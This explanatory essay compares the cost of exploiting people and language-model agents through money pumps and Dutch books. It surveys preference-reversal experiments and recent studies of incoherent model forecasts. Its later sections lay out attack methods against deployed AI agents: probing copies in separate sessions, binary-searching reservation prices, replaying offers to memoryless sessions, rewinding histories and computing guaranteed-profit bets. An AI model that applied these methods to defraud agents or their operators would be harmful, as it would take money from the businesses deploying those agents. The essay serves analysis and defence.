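# Are AI agents cheaper to exploit than people? Copies, cheap queries and sessions without memory

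## How an exploiter profits from an inconsistent agent

In decision theory, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, or a program that buys and sells for its owner. If an agent's choices are inconsistent, someone who knows where they conflict can offer it trades that each look acceptable but together leave it poorer with nothing in return. An exploiter is a party that finds such an inconsistency, or an ordinary mistake, and makes trades that profit from it. Philosophers have long used the possibility of such trades to argue about which preferences and beliefs are rational. Whether anyone could make a living from them depends mostly on the expense, since finding the inconsistency takes work and victims tend to notice.

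AI agents may change those costs. Many of them run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that replies to text it receives, and have tools for placing orders or sending payments. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that somebody with access to an AI can copy it, erase its memory or read its code. A copy here means another running instance of the same model, which responds similarly to the same input.

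### The money pump

An exploiter can profit from an agent with inconsistent preferences through a series of trades called a money pump. Suppose an agent owns a good A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. It will pay $1 for any swap that gets it something it prefers. The exploiter owns B and C. It trades B for A and a dollar, then C for B and a dollar, then A for C and a dollar. The agent now holds A again but is $3 poorer, and the exploiter has B and C again and can repeat the trades.

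A sensible rule of thumb can produce preferences that run in a circle. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean offers a job candidate three contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The candidate goes by prestige when the salaries are close and by salary when they are far apart. So he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, but assistant to full. The dean takes a $20 bribe for each change of contract, and after three changes the candidate has his first offer back and has lost $60.

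Gustafsson argues that the agent will pay because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so will give up some amount, perhaps a minimal one, to get it. The philosophical argument works as well with a penny as with $20, but an exploiter who earns only a penny a swap may not cover the cost of making the offers.

The agent in these examples treats each offer as the last. If it instead knows all three offers in advance, it can see that accepting C will lead it back to A, three dollars poorer. It prefers B to that outcome, so it stops after the first swap. Gustafsson shows that a different sequence of offers exploits this more careful agent too. The exploiter first asks for $1 to let the agent keep A and end the matter. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer C, and if it refuses that too, B. Working backwards, the agent expects that it would choose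 B over A at the last step, and therefore C over B at the step before. So at the start it is choosing between C and A less a dollar. It prefers A less a dollar, and pays to keep what it already had.

Gustafsson needs this second arrangement because he requires that the agent know the whole set-up beforehand, since losing to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. A real exploiter can ignore that requirement and use the simple pump, spreading the three swaps over three separate conversations with an agent that has no record of the earlier ones. One of the pump's assumptions, according to the LessWrong forum post *A confusion about preference orderings*, is that past trades do not influence the agent's present willingness to trade. The rules that block money pumps generally work only if the agent remembers what it has already traded or turned down.

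### The Dutch book

An exploiter can also profit from inconsistent beliefs. A betting quotient is the price at which an agent will buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if an event occurs. In Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments* (1996), an agent whose quotient is 0.75 is indifferent between the two sides of a bet at odds of 3 to 1.

Suppose an agent will pay $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The exploiter sells it both bets for $1.20. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the exploiter makes $0.20 whether or not it rains.

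| | Bet on rain | Bet on no rain | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | −$0.20 |
| It stays dry | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.20 |

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own odds but together lose it money whatever happens. The exploiter therefore doesn't need to predict the weather. If the two quotients added up to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.4, the exploiter would buy both bets from the agent instead of selling them and again make 20 cents.

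The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that for any betting quotients that break the axioms of probability, there is a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that guarantees one side a loss. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, which is roughly that no such set exists if the quotients obey the axioms. A consistent agent can still lose money if its probabilities are inaccurate. For example, an agent that prices rain at 0.6 and no rain at 0.4 is safe from a Dutch book, but it will lose money on average to someone who has good reason to think the chance of rain is 0.3.

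Most commerce involves prices for goods rather than bets, so an exploiter looks for the agent's reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If a shop's agent will sell a cable for $10 in one conversation and buy the same cable for $12 in another, it loses $2 each time someone buys the cable at the lower price and sells it back at the higher one. Even one reservation price is useful to an exploiter, because a buyer who learns that the agent will sell a $100 item for $70 has no reason to offer more.

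### The exploiter's accounts

None of this guarantees anyone a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person with incoherent odds can simply refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookie. It also cites Kennedy and Chihara (1979) for the case in which making the book would require knowledge of some very complicated logical truth, so that nobody takes advantage. These caveats count against the claim that incoherence leads to actual losses, and each of them is also an entry in the exploiter's accounts:

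profit = N × r × (g − c) − S − P

N is the number of agents the exploiter reaches, and r is the number of trades each accepts before it stops. The gain per trade is g, and c is the cost of making one, including the cost of offers the agent turns down. S is the one-time cost of finding a profitable strategy. P is the expected cost of penalties such as fines or frozen accounts. The person who never meets a bookie has N = 0, the person who refuses every bet has r = 0, and the very complicated logical truth makes S large.

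In this invented example, g is $2, as with the cable, counting a round trip as one trade. The other values are $0.10 for c, $500 for S and zero for P. Each trade then contributes $1.90.

| Case | N | r | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who stops after 3 trades | 1 | 3 | −$494.30 |
| One AI agent worked 50 times | 1 | 50 | −$405.00 |
| 1,000 copies worked 3 times each | 1,000 | 3 | $5,200.00 |
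| 1,000 copies worked 50 times each | 1,000 | 50 | $94,500.00 |

It takes 264 trades to recover the $500. In this example the copies matter more than the repetition. A single agent that falls for the trick fifty times doesn't cover the cost of the search, while a thousand copies that each catch on as fast as the person does are profitable. This is because the exploiter pays S only once, since whatever works on one copy should work on the others. If a thousand people each had a different inconsistency and each cost $500 to study, the exploiter would lose $494,300. If they all had the same one, the result would be the same as in the third row, and 88 such people would be enough to break even. So the contrast between people and AI agents depends partly on how much people differ from one another, as well as on how quickly they learn.

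Two simplifications overstate the exploiter's profit. Setting P to zero assumes there is no risk, but a one-in-ten chance of a $945,000 penalty would wipe out the whole gain in the last row, and fifty thousand odd trades are more likely to attract a penalty than three are. The formula also treats the thousand copies as separate victims. If they all work for one company, they share a budget and an accounts department, and one person who checks the books can stop all of them at once.

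### What a language-model agent keeps between sessions

A session is one self-contained interaction with an agent, such as a conversation or a task. By default, a language model carries nothing from one session into the next. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers who build on its model, Claude, send the full conversation history with every request. The agent can therefore see that it swapped A for B earlier in the same session, but the input to a new session doesn't include that swap. Anthropic also runs ready-made agents for its customers. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that these too start each session with a fresh context and lose whatever they built up when it ends, unless the operator, meaning the business that deploys the agent, attaches a memory store, a collection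 of text files that the agent reads and writes across sessions. An agent without this kind of memory is stateless, even though the companies may well hold records it never sees. OpenAI, for example, saves responses for 30 days by default.

Two copies that receive the same input can still answer differently. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Anthropic's Ruby library documentation gives a default of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1 and warns that results are not fully deterministic even at 0. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that newer model ignores the setting, so an operator can't use it to reduce the randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why outputs vary even at zero. Computers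 round when they add numbers of very different size, so the order of addition affects the sum. That order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which changes with traffic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digit can flip the choice when the two leading tokens are nearly tied. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the small model gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Many of these differences in text would presumably not change a decision to accept or refuse.

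### Probing, replay and rewinding

Discussions of how easily one could exploit an AI agent often run together three abilities that need quite different access.

Offline probing is questioning a copy that is not trading, so no money is at stake and the deployed agent never receives the questions. This affects S because the exploiter can ask a copy for its price on a bet and on the opposite bet, thousands of times and in any order, whereas a human counterparty would want to know what the questions were for. Language models do give measurably incoherent prices and preferences, so there are inconsistencies to find. Offline probing may also lower P a little, because the search leaves no trace in the operator's logs.

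The exploiter needs a close enough copy of the agent, which is harder to get than access to the same model. Kovarik and colleagues suggest viewing a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, its weights (the numbers set by training), its initial prompt and sampling settings such as temperature. Anyone who pays for access to a public model can use its architecture and weights, but the initial prompt, where the operator writes the price limits and refund rules, is usually private. An inconsistency found in the copy will probably carry over to the deployed agent if it comes from the model, but may not if it depends on a guess at the prompt. The copy may be unable to tell that it is being tested. Kovarik and colleagues assume that an agent cannot distinguish a good enough simulation from reality, though they grant that this assumption can be problematic.

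Replay means making a deployed agent the same offer again in a new session, and it raises r. The person in the worked example stops after three trades because he remembers them. A stateless agent has no memory of earlier offers, even at the fiftieth, so r depends on when the operator steps in or the money runs out rather than on how fast the agent learns. The exploiter only needs to be able to open another conversation, as any customer can, and perhaps a second account if the operator keeps track of customers. Unlike resampling, which repeats an identical request in the hope of a different answer, replay doesn't need the agent's answers to vary, and it is easiest against an agent that always accepts. But every replay is a real trade that costs the exploiter c and leaves an entry in the operator's records, so P rises along with r.

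Rewinding means returning one running agent to an earlier saved state and continuing differently. Suppose an agent bargains for ten messages and then refuses $70. An exploiter using replay would have to start again from the greeting, but one that can rewind goes back to the ninth message, tries another argument, and keeps whichever continuation ends at the best price. This raises g, and it also raises r when the refusal would have ended the dealing.

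Rewinding requires much greater access, because the exploiter must control the agent's record of the conversation. Whoever calls the model has that control. On Anthropic's Messages API, the caller sends the history and so can leave out the last exchange or even write the model's earlier replies. OpenAI lets a developer branch off from an earlier response. A customer typing into a shop's chat window doesn't make these calls, and so can't rewind the agent unless the shop has added something like a button for editing earlier messages. Anthropic also keeps old versions of each memory in a memory store, but restoring one requires access to the operator's account. An outside exploiter can therefore rewind a rented copy as often as it likes, which is a form of offline probing and lowers S, but it can rewind the deployed agent only through a carelessly designed interface or a break-in. After such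 a rewind, any payment the agent had already made is still gone from the operator's account, although the agent's history no longer contains it.

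## What limits the exploitation of people

The worked example assumed that a person stops after three trades. Some evidence on how long real people keep trading comes from psychologists and economists who have studied an inconsistency that many people share. A few of these researchers have made trades that exploit it.

### Preference reversal

This inconsistency is called preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets with about the same expected value, which is the average return over many plays. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students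 picked the bet they preferred to play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. The bets were not played for real money.

Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference every time they had picked the safer bet, later putting a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite mistake was rare. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bets they picked, and those who reversed felt as strongly as those who didn't, so indifference doesn't explain the result. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, someone pricing a bet starts from the amount he could win and doesn't lower it enough to allow for the odds. When he chooses between two bets, he has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight.

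In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) moved the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game. The 44 players, seven of them casino dealers, bet their own money. The stakes were modest, since nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents, but the players reversed their preferences about as often as the students had.

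Economists suspected that preference reversals would disappear with proper incentives. Grether and Plott's *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes experiments meant to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. One group received a flat $7, and another played or sold the bets for real money. Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003) reports that the group with real money at stake reversed more often.

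| Study | Participants and stakes | Safer-bet choices later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971 | 173 students, imaginary money, selling prices | 83% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971 | 66 students, imaginary money, buying prices | 51% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971 | 14 students, real money, selling prices | 56% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972 | 44 casino players, own money, selling prices | 81% |
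| Grether and Plott | Flat payment of $7 | 56% |
| Grether and Plott | Real money | 70% |

Many people make the same mistake in the same direction, so an exploiter would catch some people in almost any crowd with one well-designed pair of bets. But he would still have to learn each person's prices, which change over time. One student in the real-money experiment priced the same bet at 500, 650 and 550 points on three successive occasions.

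Researchers also disagree about how much of the pattern is a stable bias. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013), in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, report that between 22% and 54% of all answers were reversals across replications. When people play for real payments, the results generally fit a model in which they have stable preferences and make random errors in reporting them. If that is right, an exploiter can't assume that someone who reversed today will do so tomorrow, and would have to check again before each cycle.

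### What happens when someone trades on it

After the real-money experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had reversed their preferences and pressed them to resolve the conflict. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how a money pump would work on them, and two refused to change anything.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also produced a transcript of one of these interviews. The student has priced the riskier bet at 550 points and the safer bet at 400, but says he would take the safer one every time. Lichtenstein proposes that he buy the riskier bet from her for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, and sell that back to her for 401. He agrees to each step. Right after the swap he says, "I'm losing money". By the end of the cycle he has lost 149 points, and he asks how many times they are going to go through this.

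He notices the loss within a single round, but he can't make his prices consistent. To do that, he would have to value the riskier bet below 400 points, and he says he would only be doing so to look rational. Noticing the loss protects him because he would presumably stop trading, while remaining as inconsistent as before.

These trades were hypothetical, and real ones might have earned the exploiter much less. The students had named selling prices, but the pump works only if they buy the riskier bet, and someone who says he wouldn't sell a bet for less than $8 may not be willing to pay $8 for it. In the 1971 experiments, selling prices for the riskier bets averaged $3.56 above their expected value. A different group of students named the most they would pay for a set of generally smaller bets, and their prices averaged 4 cents below expected value.

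Economists then studied the money pump itself. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, combined preference reversals with arbitrage, which means trading for profit on inconsistent prices. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made people lose money when they reversed. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that anyone whose choices and prices conflicted had to go through a cycle of losing trades and then face the same tasks again. People who went through this after each reversal quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they also did so with new pairs of bets.

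Because the subjects were not allowed to refuse, this experiment is about how people learn from losses. It doesn't show how soon they would have quit if they had been free to. Outside a laboratory, an exploiter needs the victim's agreement for every trade, so he would probably get fewer rounds than the experimenters could.

People can also learn without losing anything. Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Cherry and Shogren in which a hypothetical example of a money pump had much the same effect as a real one. Cherry and Shogren had earlier found, with Crocker, that the lesson carried over to gambles that didn't involve money, such as a chance of seeing a grizzly bear. If an example is enough, victims may protect their friends by telling them what happened, and an exploiter who works through a community will find people harder to exploit as he goes.

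### When people don't learn

Ordinary trading seems to correct preference reversals less than a money pump does. In an experiment that controlled for imitation, Loomes and colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition but preference reversal did not. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, found that after five repetitions of an auction people's bids generally agreed with their choices, but Loomes and colleagues suspect that imitation accounts for part of this. In the auction Cox and Grether used, the person who asks the lowest price sells at the second-lowest price, so the market price that everyone sees is lower than what most people asked. If people then move their own prices towards it, the inflated prices of the riskier bets will fall furthest, and reversals will become less common even though nobody has corrected a mistake.

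The difference may be in how clearly people see the loss. Someone caught in a pump loses money within minutes of giving the answers that caused it. In an auction, a seller who asks too much for a bet often fails to sell it. He loses no money, and he may never realise that he passed up a better deal.

An exploiter can use this by stopping before the pump is complete. The riskier bet in the transcript had an expected value of 385 points, and the student was willing to pay 550. If Lichtenstein had sold him the bet and let him play it, she would have gained 165 points on average, more than the 149 she would have made from the full cycle. He would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of winning 1,600 points, so a loss would have looked like bad luck. She would have had to pay out whenever he won, but across thousands of players the wins and losses would average out.

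Lotteries and casinos work roughly this way. A single slot machine design takes money from a very large number of people, and the machine's owner doesn't need to study any of them individually. Many players return for years even though they remember losing. Even in the Las Vegas experiment, where an entrance fee meant that the best possible player could only expect to break even, 8 of the 44 players came back and completed at least one more game. The average result was a loss of $2.36.

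Gambling is imperfect evidence of exploitation, because people may enjoy it and see their losses as the price of an evening out. People also get tired or bored. A full game at the Four Queens took between one and four hours, and players finished 53 of the 86 games the dealer started.

### "I'd catch on after a round or two"

People often defend inconsistent preferences by saying that they would notice the trick after a round or two and stop dealing with whoever was cheating them. The student in the transcript and the subjects in Chu and Chu's experiment both support this, at least where one exploiter repeats one trick. The standard reply is that many exploiters could take turns over several years, and each would meet a victim with no particular reason to distrust him.

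How well experience protects a victim depends on what he has learned. If he has only learned to avoid one dealer, he will lose to the next. Chu and Chu's subjects had learned something about the trades, which should help against anyone who offers similar ones. But applying that lesson to a new set of bets in an experiment is much easier than applying it to a stranger's new proposal two years later.

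Taking turns is also expensive when the sums are small. At three trades per turn, it would take 88 exploiters to recover the search cost in the worked example. They would all have to find the same person and share what they knew about him, even if he forgot everything between turns. He might well notice the losses in his bank balance. He could also complain to the police or sue, and a scheme with 88 participants would be hard to keep secret.

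The sums in fraud are larger, and fraudsters do something like taking turns with the same victim. They sell one another lists of people who have paid before, which saves the buyer much of the work of finding victims. The next caller may claim to be a lawyer or an investigator who can get the stolen money back for a fee. The victim remembers the first fraud, and his wish to undo it makes the second one plausible. Memory therefore protects people much better against a repeat of the same offer than against a new story.

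Loomes and colleagues think people's immunity to confidence tricks probably comes less from consistent preferences than from simple rules, such as not responding to unsolicited offers at the door or by email. People can follow such a rule without understanding what is wrong with a particular story, so it also covers stories they have never heard before. But someone who doesn't have the rule, or who makes an exception for a caller who sounds official, may be open to a series of frauds.

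Unlike a money pump, repeat fraud depends on lies, and its victims may have consistent preferences about the deal they think they are getting. But it still exploits an ordinary mistake, and the penalty term in the profit equation has to include the risk of prison.

### Cheaper persuasion

For most of history, a fraudster who wanted to tailor his story to each victim had to spend hours doing it or pay someone else to. AI is changing this. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

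That result is about how well AI persuades people, but its advantage in cost is probably even larger. A canvasser earns a wage and talks to one person at a time, while one language model can hold thousands of conversations at once and adapt each to the person. If fraudsters can use it as effectively, they will no longer have to choose between sending everybody the same crude message and working carefully on a few people.

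People may be more guarded when a stranger's proposal benefits the stranger than when they are asked to give to charity. A person who ignores every unsolicited message is also about as safe as before language models. Those who reply and lose money will usually remember it, so the fraudster will need a different story next time, but a language model can write one at very little extra cost.

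## Mapping an agent's prices and preferences by questioning a copy

The student in Lichtenstein's interview told her his prices, but he was objecting by the end of the first cycle. An exploiter with a copy of an AI agent can get the same information without meeting objections by asking for each price in a new session, so that the copy never sees two of its answers together.

The exploiter first chooses events or goods whose prices should be consistent with each other, such as a bet on rain and a bet on no rain. He records the copy's answers in a table and has a computer work out which trades at those prices would earn him the most. He approaches the deployed agent only after that.

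### How many questions it takes

Suppose a shop's agent will sell an item for $70 or more, and the exploiter knows only that this minimum is between $0 and $100. He offers the copy $50 and it refuses. In a new session he offers $75 and it accepts, so the minimum is between those two prices. He keeps offering the midpoint of the remaining range: $62.50, $68.75, $71.88, $70.31 and $69.53. After seven offers, he knows the minimum is between $69.53 and $70.31. Seven offers always narrow the range to less than 1% of its starting width, because each offer halves it and 2⁷ is 128. If he had made these offers to the deployed agent, he would have bought the item three times.

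This search assumes the agent always gives the same answer at the same price. If one answer in ten were wrong, all seven answers would be right only 48% of the time. Putting each offer to the copy in five sessions and taking the majority answer raises that to 94%, but takes 35 questions instead of seven.

To find a money pump, the exploiter needs to know which goods the agent prefers to which. A hundred goods make 4,950 pairs, and he asks about each pair once. He can then check all 161,700 groups of three for cycles without further questions. He doesn't need to check for longer cycles, because any agent that has one also has a cycle of three. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. It must also prefer either C to A, which makes A, B and C a cycle, or A to C, which makes A, C and D a cycle. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

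Sorting the goods by preference would take at most 573 comparisons, but it would miss the cycles, because sorting infers the remaining pairs on the assumption that the preferences are consistent. Even after comparing every pair, the exploiter doesn't know how much the agent will pay for a swap. To find out, he needs another seven offers per swap, or 21 for a cycle of three.

The costs below assume that each question uses 200 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including any reasoning before the answer. The prices are invented round figures of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A cheaper or more expensive model would change the costs in proportion.

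| Task | Questions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation price, to within 1% | 7 | $0.04 |
| Reservation prices for 100 goods | 700 | $3.78 |
| Every pair among 100 goods | 4,950 | $26.73 |
| Every pair, asked five times | 24,750 | $133.65 |

If the exploiter has to add 5,000 tokens of guessed instructions to every question to make the copy resemble the deployed agent, the cost in the third row rises to $76.23, still much less than the $500 search cost in the first worked example. His own time and any mismatch between the copy and the deployed agent are each likely to cost him more than the tokens. A person who took ten seconds over each of the 4,950 pairs would need almost 14 hours, and would also remember some earlier answers and might try to match them.

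### Turning probabilities into bets

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, set out the calculation for bets. They treat each probability a model states as its betting quotient, list every outcome that the events can distinguish, and look for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit:

sure profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The exploiter stakes bᵢ on event i, where a negative bᵢ is a bet against it. The part in square brackets is his profit in his worst outcome, and he chooses the bets that make it as large as possible. Without a limit on the total stake, he could raise the profit indefinitely by scaling up every bet.

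Finding the best bets is a linear program, a type of problem that ordinary software solves quickly. The exploiter chooses his stakes to maximize t, the least he earns in any outcome. His earnings in each outcome are a weighted sum of the stakes.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range and 0.3833 that it would fall in the range next to it. Asked about the two ranges together, it gave 0.8167, although the separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. If each bet pays $100 when it wins, an exploiter could buy bets on the two separate ranges for a total of $78.33 and sell a bet on the combined range for $81.67. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so he would make $3.34 on $300 staked, or about 0.0111 per unit staked.

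The same number also measures how far the model's answers are from a coherent forecast, meaning one that obeys the rules of probability:

sure profit = min over π of [ max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ]

Here π assigns a probability to each outcome, and (Mπ)ᵢ is the resulting probability of event i. If a coherent forecast π is taken as the truth, the exploiter's best bet is to put his whole stake on the event with the largest pricing error. The coherent forecast that makes this largest error as small as possible therefore sets a ceiling on what he can guarantee, and by the minimax theorem he can reach it. In the example, raising both parts by 0.0111 and lowering the whole by 0.0111 makes the three prices coherent, and no smaller adjustment would.

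The calculation gets harder as the list of events grows. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no events have over a billion possible combinations. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) points out that the problem is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large case. An exploiter can still practically check small groups of events, such as all pairs and triples. He will miss some inconsistencies this way, but he only needs to find one he can profit from.

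### Incoherent forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models 365,100 questions about 100 stock-days. A stock-day is one stock on one date, here between August and December 2025. In a typical prompt, the researchers listed the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled by their usual variation, without naming the company, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in some range. Four basic ranges combine to make 14 events, and the researchers asked about each event in an independent session to imitate a service that gets its questions from unrelated users.

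Most of the questions went to GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download. An exploiter's mean sure profit from it was 0.0021 per unit staked. It answered to four decimal places, so rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of that. GPT-OSS-120B was also the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.1994, which is about what an exploiter would make from an agent that priced both rain and no rain at 0.70.

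Accuracy varied much less. The models' Brier scores (the average squared error of their forecasts) ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but an operator who compared models on accuracy alone could easily miss a hundredfold difference in how much they would lose to a Dutch book.

An exploiter can choose both the questions and their wording, and both affected the results. GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when the events linked two stocks or two days. The number of events didn't fully explain this, because when Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of the same size, the more closely linked sets still gave a higher sure profit, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised the sure profit as much as tenfold. Remarks that the user felt optimistic or that his gut said 70% had the largest effects, but mentioning having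 had coffee that morning also made a difference.

Adding relevant information didn't reliably help either. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but a news headline or instructions for making the forecast made them less coherent.

The incoherence was also stable. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical across all five, and averaging them reduced the incoherence only modestly. If the deployed agent is that steady, an exploiter who finds a mispriced bet by questioning a copy can expect the agent to offer the same price when he trades later.

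When all 14 questions appeared in one prompt, the sure profit fell to about the size of a rounding error. The model could evidently make its probabilities consistent when it saw all the questions together. So an exploiter should ask the questions separately when mapping the prices, and should probably offer the bets separately too, since an agent offered all 14 at once might correct its prices.

Andrews and Sarkar stress that the forecasts were not tradable and that their "profits" measure incoherence rather than financial returns. A real trading agent would normally sell at a higher price than it buys. If it kept a margin of one cent on each side of a $1 bet, the exploiter's profit per dollar staked would fall by one cent. The exploiter had a sure profit that large against GPT-OSS-120B on only 6 of the 100 stock-days, so the margin would have protected the model on the other 94. Mistral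 Small 3.2 would still have lost about 19 cents per dollar staked on average.

The map would also go out of date. Prices for tomorrow's return are useless the day after tomorrow, so the exploiter would have to ask again for every stock and every date. If each prompt used 1,200 input tokens, 14 questions would cost about $0.10 at the invented prices above, and at the average profit from GPT-OSS-120B he would have to stake about $50 to earn that back. This expense is small but recurs daily, so it belongs partly in the cost of each trade rather than in the one-time search cost. Prices for bets on more distant dates would stay useful longer. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the mean sure profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080.

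### Separate sessions and different wordings

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested more directly whether separate sessions cause the incoherence. They asked three models about future events such as elections, wars and share prices, first with each question in its own chat and then with the related questions in a single conversation. The 30 scenarios included events paired with their opposites, series of thresholds, and single events worded in two ways.

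In separate chats, almost every combination of model and question type produced violations in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B.

Some of the gaps were large. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% probability that it wouldn't. An exploiter who sold the model both bets at those prices would receive $1.23 and pay out $1. The model also gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90% chance that they would close below $140. Any close below $140 is also below $150, so buying the first bet from the model and selling it the second earns at least 10 cents.

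These rates measure how often the models were inconsistent, not how much an exploiter could earn, because Filbry and colleagues counted a gap of one percentage point the same as a gap of twenty. They also allowed some randomness in the answers, so part of the difference between two chats may be chance. A few of the pairs they treat as equivalent would not be equivalent in a contract. In one pair, the first question is whether courts will "block" a set of restrictions on mail-in ballots, and the second is whether courts will "strike down" the same restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily and later uphold it, so an exploiter who bought one bet and sold the other could lose money.

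When two wordings do mean the same thing but get different prices, the exploiter can buy under one and sell under the other. Dragonevskiy gives a reason to expect such differences from any model that learns by predicting text. Suppose half of the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. If 60% of the text in the first style comes from people who assert the claim, and 40% of the text in the second style does, a perfect predictor will price the claim at 0.60 when asked in the first style and 0.40 when asked in the second. The exploiter buys at 0.40, sells at 0.60 and keeps 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

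More generally, if the two shares are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the profit on each pair of bets is ρ. More training text of the same kind wouldn't remove this profit, since both prices correctly predict what such authors would write. But a customer chooses how to phrase his question, and his phrasing is no evidence about whether the claim is true.

Dragonevskiy measured this on four small models by asking the same things in Russian with yes-or-no answers and in English with true-or-false answers.

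| Model | Median sure profit within one format | Mean sure profit across formats | Claims with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The largest Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and which of two people was older, but not about the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers, where the median profit was over 0.4. It was inconsistent about facts it didn't reliably know, so an exploiter would do best to look for obscure subjects.

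This evidence is weaker than Andrews and Sarkar's. The paper has a single author and no outside review, and it tests models far smaller than most businesses would use. Dragonevskiy had planned to drop the project if the within-format figures came out below 0.05. They did, and he made the cross-format comparison afterwards. He found that the 7B model was close to certain about almost everything, and such a model can be perfectly coherent and still lose heavily on the claims it gets wrong.

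### Prices before and after news

An agent's prices can also conflict over time. Suppose it prices a bet at $0.70 today and considers good and bad news equally likely tomorrow. It will price the same bet at $0.80 after good news and $0.40 after bad news. Those prices average $0.60, so today's price is 10 cents too high by the agent's own expectations.

The exploiter makes three trades. Today he sells the agent the bet for $0.70 and pays the agent $0.60 for a contract that will pay him whatever price the agent puts on the bet tomorrow. When the news arrives, he collects $0.80 or $0.40 on the contract and uses all of it to buy the bet back. Either way, he ends up with $0.10 and no remaining bets.

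*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) derives the most that anyone can extract this way from an agent that must always have enough money to cover what it might owe. The limit, as a share of the agent's wealth, is D/(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance between today's forecast and the average of the forecasts the agent expects to make after the news. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. In the example D is 0.10, so an agent with $1,000 can be made to lose at most $90.91. If D is zero, there is no sure loss.

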